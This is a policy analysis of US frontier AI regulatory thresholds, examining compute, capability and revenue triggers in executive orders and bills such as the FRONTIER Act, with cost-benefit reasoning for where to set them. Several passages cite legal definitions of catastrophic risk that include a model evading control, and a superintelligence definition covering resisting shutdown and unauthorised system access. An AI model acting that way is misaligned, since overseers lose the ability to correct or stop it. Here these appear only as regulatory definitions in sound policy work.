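# Weighing federal AI capability thresholds: effects on innovation, competitiveness and safety research

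## What AI thresholds are and what has to be weighed

Proposals to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models, usually called frontier models, nearly always begin with a threshold that determines which developers must report, submit to tests or stop. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under heavier scrutiny. Many older laws use such rules. The Federal Reserve pays closer attention to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and employers with ten workers or fewer are exempt from some of the paperwork on workplace injuries. Every threshold is somewhat imprecise, because most risks rise gradually while the legal requirements change abruptly at the fixed value.

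California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. Federal policy in December 2026 consists of a voluntary testing scheme and many competing bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though a Republican president makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

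### Training compute

Most AI thresholds so far are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs data through it, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, which use numbers stored with a movable decimal point (Federal Register, 2023). A developer therefore cannot avoid the count by switching number formats.

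The total can be calculated from the model's design or from the hardware. For language models, a common rule of thumb based on design is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the operations each one sustains per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

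The hardware method can also be used to estimate the cost of a run. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $210 million. A run of 10^23 operations costs a thousandth of that, about $210,000.

Regulators like this measure for practical reasons. Bommasani and colleagues point out that fairly authoritative counting methods exist, that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that the data center's operator may be able to check it. But they think the count has limited value as a proxy for risk.

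### Compute, capability and entity thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The best-known American example is the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. A capability threshold depends on what tests show a model can do. For example, under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". An entity threshold depends on facts about the developer. ArcaMax reported that the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would apply its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

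Drafters can also combine thresholds. A bill that the AI developer Anthropic has circulated in Congress would cover only firms that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

It matters when each fact becomes known and who can check it. A developer can read last year's revenue off its accounts and estimate compute before a run begins, but it can't test a model until the model exists. A duty about how to handle training data makes little sense if the developer learns that it is covered only after training is over. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a capability test, whereas verifying compute takes some view into the data center. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning that if firms decide for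 themselves whether a law covers them, hardly any will probably file anything.

They advise starting with the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to protect startups, a threshold based on revenue or staff size fits. If they want to prevent misuse of a specific dangerous capability, they should test for that capability.

### How thresholds entered policy

Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these partly as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could hardly tell from this description whether it had to report, so the order also set numerical thresholds to apply until Commerce wrote better ones. These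 were 10^26 training operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The European Union had meanwhile set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the general American figure. A model above 10^25 is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the regulator may also weigh other facts, including test results, data set size and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can raise an alert about models that the threshold misses.

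California's SB 1047 would have set its threshold at $100 million in training cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead the work that became the California Report, published in June 2025. Its chapter on scoping, meaning the choice of whom a rule covers, advises against using generic measures of company size or compute alone. At most, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute as a simple first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. For safety rules, they prefer test results and observed impact, but concede that nobody has settled which tests to trust. Readers of the draft disagreed about compute thresholds, with some calling them necessary and others wanting a firmer rejection, but all agreed that these thresholds have significant flaws. The chapter's most useful recommendation may be its last, that lawmakers provide a way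 to replace the metric itself as well as the number attached to it.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The lightest duty is reporting. Under Executive Order 14110, a covered company had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Disclosure of this general kind need not cost much because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, firms already produce much of the information for their own use.

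Testing goes further because someone outside the company examines the model. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. For now such testing is voluntary, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does much of it.

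CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and a friendlier approach to industry in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a later secretary could presumably reshape it again. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed early on to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the office's parent agency, access to major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release in May 2026 (ABC Color, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA*, 2026). President Trump has since told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead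 of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the office's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The draft bill that would write the office into law still uses the older name, CAISI.

An audit covers the developer as well as the model, including whether the company follows its own safety plan. Under Anthropic's draft, registered outside evaluators would do the audits and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent danger. Reporting, testing and audits together make up a monitoring regime, which lets the government follow what models can do without stopping anyone.

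A restriction limits who may use a model, or for what, while a pause halts its release, use or further development. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic's draft would allow a halt only if a federal judge ordered it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes something close to a pause that happened without any such statute, when an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

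The harm done by a badly placed threshold depends on which of these duties it triggers. If a threshold wrongly catches fifty harmless models, a reporting rule would lead to fifty unnecessary filings, while a pause would keep fifty products out of use. Nobody can therefore judge whether 10^26 is too low without knowing what happens to a developer who crosses it.

### Coverage and precision

Critics of a threshold often conflate the complaint that it covers the wrong models with the complaint that its wording is too tight or too loose. A legislator can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

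A rule's coverage is over-inclusive if it includes models or developers that do not pose the risk it targets. For example, a threshold based on total company revenue would cover a large, established firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. A rule is under-inclusive if it misses models or developers that do pose the risk. In August 2026 the White House told developers that its testing program would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reported. If an open-weight model reaches the level of hacking skill that Executive Order 14409 addresses, the program will miss it, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Officials are able to test such models, since CAISI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST.

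A single threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. A revenue test that covers a large firm dabbling in AI may miss a small company with a very powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the developer of that Chinese model, as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

A rule is over-specified if its details are so precise that it goes out of date, or that a developer can satisfy it without reducing the risk. Executive Order 14110 also required owners to report large computing clusters, defined as machines in a single data center, connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Two clusters half that size in separate buildings could together do the same work, but neither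 would meet the definition. The order's drafters evidently saw the problem, since they told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date.

An under-specified rule is too vague for developers and researchers to tell whether it covers them. Executive Order 14409 has this defect because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it does not define "covered frontier model". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the officials responsible finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it. Developers can at least ask the government about their own models, while outside researchers have to guess. The government could publish the threshold and still keep its tests secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades published the encryption strength or chip performance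 that brings a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

The remedies also differ. Officials can fix bad coverage by changing the threshold or measuring something else, and bad wording by redrafting. A power to update the rule helps with either problem, provided it lets officials both tighten and loosen the rule. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, the FRONTIER Act would allow Commerce to raise the bill's thresholds by rule. That would help if the bill covers too many developers, but not if it covers too few.

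### Innovation, competitiveness and safety research

The benefit of a threshold is the harm it prevents. The Great American AI Act draft refers to a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that, judging by the incidents AI companies had disclosed, nothing on that scale had yet occurred, so an assessor has to rely partly on prediction to estimate the benefits. Against these benefits, the assessor has to weigh the effects on innovation, competitiveness and safety research, which people who argue about AI policy tend to blur. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the draft, warned that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies "to innovate and compete", as if these were one activity.

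Domestic innovation is the flow of new models, products and companies within the United States. A rule reduces it by preventing a startup from opening or by delaying a model's release by six months, regardless of what happens in other countries.

Competitiveness is relative and depends on the American lead, the time by which the best US models are ahead of the best foreign ones. Only a handful of companies determine that lead. If a rule drove a hundred small firms that build products on other people's models out of business, innovation would suffer badly, but the lead might not change at all. Delaying the one leading developer by a month would hardly affect the number of new firms, yet it could shrink the lead by as much as a month. If foreign developers had to meet the same rule and lost the same month, there would be less innovation everywhere and the lead would stay the same.

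Academic and independent safety researchers study the risks of AI models without working for the developers. Much of their research is about whether models are dangerous in the first place. They need access to models, a moderate amount of compute and some confidence that their tests are legal. A threshold can hurt them by putting their own work under duties meant for large companies. It can also help them, since disclosure gives them material to study. Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure accompanied by safe harbors, which are legal protections for outsiders who evaluate models. The effect on research also matters for the threshold itself, because officials who want to revise it need evidence about which models are dangerous. If all of that evidence comes from the regulated companies, officials are in a poor position to judge it.

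A rule can easily spare one of these and burden another. At the illustrative prices above, a 10^26 threshold applies to training runs costing around $210 million. Few if any university groups could pay for one, so the burden falls almost entirely on the leading companies. Executive Order 14110's 10^23 threshold for biological models applied to runs costing around $210,000. It covered projects that a well-funded academic biology laboratory could afford, but would not have applied to a company training a general-purpose chatbot.

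## What bills, orders and agency rules tell the assessor to count

The law limits what a federal official may consider when setting an AI threshold. If Congress lists criteria in a statute, a court can strike down a rule that ignores them or relies on factors Congress did not intend the official to consider. If the statute lists none, presidential orders on regulatory analysis provide much of the guidance. A bill's wording therefore determines part of the assessment before anyone has collected evidence. Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills by December 2026, but the bills differ a good deal in what they would have officials count.

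### Tiers and acceptable risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed criteria. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte promised the bill would keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" and keep the United States in the lead. The bill's criteria include neither aim.

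The FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross the threshold.

Every company above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A company becomes a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $1 billion would pay for nearly five training runs of 10^26 operations. Large developers would also have to publish a risk management plan, register with Commerce and hire an outside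 firm each year to audit whether they follow the plan.

A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It would have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside assessor that judges whether the plan itself is good enough. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

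The bill also limits which harms an assessor may count. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in the Great American AI Act draft. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. A thousand separate AI frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion. A collapse in share prices would not qualify either, because the bill's definition of property excludes lost equity value.

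Outside assessors would then have to decide whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The developer passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the resulting loss.

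Suppose that a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the model passes without it. The definition compares only total benefits with total risks, so it doesn't require a further safeguard even when the safeguard is well worth its cost. It also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Commerce could correct for this when it writes the minimum requirements for risk plans, but the definition would not require it to.

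The bill also does not specify whose benefits count. An assessor might count new medicines, the developer's profits and the American lead over foreign competitors, or might count only the medicines. Two honest assessors who agree on all the facts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill's harshest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not have to consider the model's benefits or the harm a suspension would do. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A company that asked for a hearing on a provisional order would get one, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence.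 These procedures would protect a developer against a careless order, but a well-founded order would stand even if it did more harm than good.

### Who could move the thresholds

To keep the 10^26 threshold and the dollar figures current, Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Any change would need public notice and comment, and would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

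The section nearly defines good coverage. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best includes the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. But every real threshold will cover some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones, and the bill gives no guidance on how many harmless developers it is worth covering to catch one dangerous one.

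The Under Secretary would also have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, inflation, and how a new threshold would affect certain regulated companies. Some of these factors are reasons to raise the threshold. If computation becomes cheaper, small firms with ordinary products may start crossing 10^26 operations. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, a dangerous capability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take only 2.5 × 10^25 at the first two-year review. The Under Secretary might then conclude from the bill's criteria that the threshold should fall, but would have no power to lower it.

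This limit is defensible because a company planning a large investment would know that officials could not bring it under the law by lowering a threshold, and Congress would keep the decision to regulate more firms. Rep. Lori Trahan's official summary describes the rulemaking authority as narrow, so the sponsors presumably intended the limit. Without another act of Congress, though, officials could correct only a threshold that covers too many companies, a mistake that regulated companies already have good reason to point out.

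The list of affected companies is narrow too. It covers the "entities subject to sections 5 and 6" of the bill, which deal with large and very large developers and the outside assessors. Read literally, it excludes small developers that have crossed the compute threshold and must publish model reports. It also excludes universities, as well as startups that build on other companies' models, although the Under Secretary might still hear from both during the comment period.

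The bill may change before anyone applies these criteria. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would let states keep stricter AI laws and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It will also need a new number, because bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027.

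### What other bills count

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same compute threshold but has no revenue or spending test. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The model would not have to pass the tests, so a developer could release it even after an alarming report from the department.

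The bill treats economic competition mainly as something AI might damage. It lists a "significant erosion" of competition among the incidents the tests should look for, and the department's plan for permanent oversight must evaluate that danger. It doesn't require the department to ask whether the testing itself puts American developers at a disadvantage. An official who followed the bill's list carefully would therefore write a long account of the harm from AI that barely covered the harm from regulating it.

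The update process in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more balanced than the FRONTIER Act's, because the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition that covers more systems or fewer, or one that doesn't use compute. The new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so any change would probably be slow.

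Some newer bills use capability thresholds. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require reports about models that a company uses only internally, including any model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

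If officials wrongly decided that a model can accelerate research, the mistake would do far more harm under the Sanders-Casar bill than under the reporting bill. The pause would also begin before the agency exists, so nobody would have assessed the harm from stopping development when it stopped, and the agency might then take years to hire people who could.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 comes closest to requiring a study of the burdens of AI regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO would have to list the federal laws and rules that directly affect AI innovation or place too heavy a burden on AI infrastructure, such as its energy supply. It would also assess how well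 federal agencies are adopting AI and recommend changes.

This study would address innovation by listing federal rules that hinder it. GAO would not have to estimate the harm that any of those rules prevents, and the summary does not include the American lead or independent safety research in the study. If the draft became law, its own duties for frontier developers would be federal rules that directly affect AI innovation, so GAO could presumably examine them too. It could then report how they hinder innovation, but it would have no instruction to report their benefits.

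Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft among several committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills carrying most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. That bill also orders a GAO report, but on whether there are enough outside assessors and whether they are independent of the AI industry. The findings would be useful, since a law that relies on outside assessors will fail if there are none to hire, but they would not show Congress whether 10^26 was the right number.

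Executive Order 14409 leaves officials to weigh the effects of thresholds. The order has "innovation" in its title, and *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, in Hindustan Times, reports that President Trump has warned that burdensome regulation could make the country lose its place in the technology race. Officials who decide which models to test therefore probably consider competitiveness, but outsiders cannot check how much weight they give it because the White House has not disclosed the framework. The same article describes a bill Senator Amy Klobuchar was preparing in September that would require developers to work with government experts to test models for nuclear and biological dangers.

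### Duties that apply to every agency rule

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, Commerce would have to follow the general rules on regulatory analysis each time it changed a threshold. Those rules apply only to agencies, so Congress can write a 10^26 threshold into a statute without estimating its cost.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has been the foundation of this system since 1993. It directs agencies to assess the costs and benefits of a rule and its alternatives, including having no rule. Unless a statute requires otherwise, agencies should choose the approach with the largest net benefit. An agency applying this principle would adopt the $10 million safeguard in the example above because it saves far more than it costs, though the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable mitigation would not require it.

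Executive Order 12866 also names two effects that the AI bills mostly omit, innovation and competitiveness. Agencies must consider "incentives for innovation" when they design a rule. They must also include harm to productivity, employment and competitiveness in a detailed count of costs if the rule has an annual effect of at least $100 million on the economy, or if it materially harms a sector, competition, jobs or certain other interests. A rule about frontier AI might fall short of the dollar figure because it would apply to so few companies. Ten companies would each have to spend $10 million a year to reach it. Commerce would then have to judge whether the rule materially harmed the AI sector before doing the detailed count, although assessing that harm is a large part of the count's purpose.

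The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, explains in Circular A-4 how to do the calculations. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump directed OMB in Executive Order 14192 to withdraw that revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

For AI, the most important difference between the 2003 and 2023 versions may be the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. The 2003 version uses 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version had a default of 2 percent. Preventing $1 billion in damage ten years from now is worth about $820 million today at 2 percent, $744 million at 3 percent and $508 million at 7 percent. Because compliance costs begin at once, a high rate makes precautions against distant harm look worse. The rate matters much less to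 someone who expects the harm within two years.

Circular A-4 also requires a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the new rule. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and many of these companies publish safety plans anyway, so only the work a federal rule adds counts as its cost. Likewise, the benefits of precautions that companies were already taking don't count as benefits of the rule. If officials cannot estimate a benefit, the circular recommends break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost.

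The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires an agency to analyze a rule's effect on small businesses, small nonprofits and small local governments unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of them. An agency can easily certify this for a threshold of 10^26, because a small business can't spend $210 million on a training run. But courts have held that agencies need to consider only the small entities that a rule directly regulates. If a testing requirement delayed a new model and two hundred startups had to postpone products based on it, the agency could still truthfully certify that it had regulated no small business. For an assessor who cares about domestic innovation, this is probably the largest gap in the standard analysis.

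President Trump has added orders that emphasize the costs of regulation. Executive Order 14192 requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. It exempts rules connected with national security, so whether it covers an AI threshold may depend on how Commerce describes the rule's purpose. Raising a threshold would presumably count as deregulation because it relieves companies of duties, while lowering one would require offsetting repeals unless the exemption applied. Even if Congress let Commerce move a threshold in either direction, the agency would therefore find it easier to raise it.

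Executive Order 14219, from February 2025, told agencies to look for rules that unjustifiably impede technological innovation or research and development, and to consider the same factors when they evaluate new rules. This is the clearest instruction to count effects on research. But it covers research of every kind, so an agency could satisfy it by considering only effects on the developers' own laboratories.

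| Text | Trigger | Main duty | Innovation, competitiveness or research named |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; plans, audits and outside assessment in the higher tiers | None among the criteria |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing before release | Competitiveness, as something AI may help or harm |
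| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier models, with the main duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Risk plan, outside audit and incident reports | Innovation, in a GAO study |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government | Innovation, in the title |
| Executive Order 12866 | A significant rule from a federal agency | Analysis of costs and benefits | Innovation and competitiveness |
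| Executive Order 14219 | A new rule from a federal agency | Consider whether the rule is an unjustified obstacle | Innovation, and research and development |

### The 2024 reporting proposal

Commerce has once taken an AI threshold through part of this process. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting duties in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 permanent. Companies would have had to report quarterly if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau had already begun adjusting the technical conditions, raising the networking speed in its definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

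The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies and estimated their combined burden at about 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company, or two months of one employee's time. At $150 an hour, each company would spend about $50,000 a year, less than 1/3,000 of the cost of one training run at the threshold. On this evidence, it is implausible that the paperwork would slow American AI.

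An estimate of burden hours measures only the work of collecting and filing information. It leaves out the harm to a company if its training plans leak from a government database, and the effects of a firm keeping a run just under 10^26 to avoid reporting. These effects may well be small, but the estimate provides no evidence about them. It also leaves out the benefits of the reports, which were supposed to show the government what the leading developers were building. The value of that knowledge depends on whether officials would have acted on it, so an assessor would need at least one example of a decision that the reports might have changed.

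The maximum of fifteen companies also reflected 2024 prices. A fixed compute threshold covers more firms as training gets cheaper, so the total burden would have grown each year even if no one amended the rule.

The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the government had collected enough reports to check the estimates against experience. The case suggests only that reporting at 10^26 would have been cheap for those who had to file. It doesn't show what audits or pauses at the same threshold would cost, because the bureau never proposed any.

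### If-then pacing

Another approach is to agree in advance on what would justify a heavier duty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international tools to "pace" automated AI development. They worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems. IFP found the letter too vague to act on and proposed a more precise version.

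Under IFP's plan, officials would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would act only if a company crossed a threshold, and would then encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research. The company could use them to serve customers, develop new applications, make AI research safer or better prepare society for its dangers. IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing office, to write guidelines that include such thresholds and rules for how closely people must supervise automated research. It does not argue that a slowdown is needed now.

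IFP also lists five tests for any policy adopted in the meantime. The policy should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. IFP comes closer than any of the bills to covering innovation, competitiveness and safety research, because its tests include the first two and some of the resources would go to the third.

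A conditional rule suits the current evidence. IFP cites a forecast by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, that AI will have automated over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It also reports that Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, saw no recent acceleration in overall capabilities as of August 2026. Someone who trusts the METR forecast and someone who doubts it could both accept a rule that takes effect only if the acceleration occurs, since the doubter would expect it to impose almost no burden.

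This works only if officials can tell when a company has crossed the threshold. To do so, they need information held by the companies, such as how much research the models do unsupervised and how much faster new models arrive as a result. IFP recommends that companies publish much of this information but opposes a legal duty to do so. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management and related matters. A company approaching a threshold could then stop publishing the figures that showed it, and would have good reason to.

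IFP also argues, without measurements, that pacing need not slow innovation overall. Researchers who move from automated AI research to medical applications may produce something valuable, but their company presumably valued their earlier work more, or it would have moved them already. The American lead could shrink even if total innovation did not. IFP concedes that enforcement within the United States alone might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, so it wants the government to develop technology for verifying an international agreement. Until that technology exists, an assessor should count the possible loss of the lead against pacing.

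### Proposals for a select committee

No bill described here orders a study that weighs a threshold's effects on innovation, competitiveness and independent safety research against the harm it prevents. Congress could require such a study by creating a select committee, which covers a particular subject, or a joint committee, which has members from both chambers. The resolution that establishes the committee can specify what it must investigate and when it must report.

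The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents a joint committee of both chambers as the best way to get action on automated AI research, which the center considers a serious and urgent threat. Senator Ben Ray Luján has asked for a bipartisan committee of the Senate alone. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Luján wants it to hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them. Luján argues that AI cuts across the responsibilities of committees on security, energy, biotechnology, finance and employment. The effects of a threshold, good and bad, also cut across those responsibilities. A commerce committee will hear mostly about companies and an intelligence committee about foreign rivals, and neither has much reason to ask how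 a threshold affects university researchers.

Luján's letter did not define his committee's jurisdiction in detail, so the committee might not study any of this. The record of earlier working groups is not encouraging either. They produced road maps and basic proposals but failed to advance bills any further, according to Hindustan Times.

The choice was still open at the start of December. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish AI rules quickly in the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. On December 1, Senator Chris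 Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position.

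## How to set a line when errors in both directions are costly

Even without instructions from Congress, an assessor has to decide how many harmless models a threshold may cover for each dangerous one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple rule for this that requires only three quantities.

### The basic decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model poses the danger a duty addresses. Let Co be the loss from covering a harmless model, including the developer's own expenses, delays to products that other firms build on the model, any loss of the American lead and any safety research forgone. Let Cu be the net loss from missing a dangerous model, which is the harm the duty would have prevented minus the losses the duty itself would have caused.

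Officials who cover the model make a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of covering it is (1 − p) × Co. The expected cost of leaving it out is p × Cu. Covering pays when the second figure is larger, which happens when

p > Co / (Co + Cu).

If regulation could avert $1 billion in harm from a dangerous model, a reporting duty that costs $20 million per harmless model is justified when p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. A pause that costs $500 million per harmless model is justified only when p is above 500/1,500, or about 33 percent. A developer whose model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous should therefore have to report it but not pause. The $20 million figure is a generous allowance for leaks and delays. If reporting cost only the $50,000 a year per company implied by the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the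 cutoff would be 0.005 percent.

The ratio of Cu to Co provides guidance that the FRONTIER Act's instructions for reviewing thresholds lack. In this example, it is worth covering up to fifty harmless models to catch one dangerous one if the duty is reporting, but only up to two if the duty is a pause. A single threshold will be wrong for at least one duty, so each needs its own.

The relevant probability is the chance that a model just above the threshold is dangerous, which may differ greatly from the average for all models above it. If 2 percent of models trained with 10^26 operations are dangerous, and 33 percent of those trained with 10^27, then reporting should begin at about 10^26 and pauses at about 10^27. Pausing a hundred models at 10^26 would cost $49 billion for the 98 harmless ones and avert $2 billion in harm from the other two. A few very dangerous models far above 10^26 could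 raise the average enough to make that pause look worthwhile.

Cu also depends on the duty, because a report averts harm only if somebody acts on it. If officials could use reports to prevent a tenth of the $1 billion in harm, Cu would be $100 million and the cutoff for the $20 million reporting duty would rise to about 17 percent.

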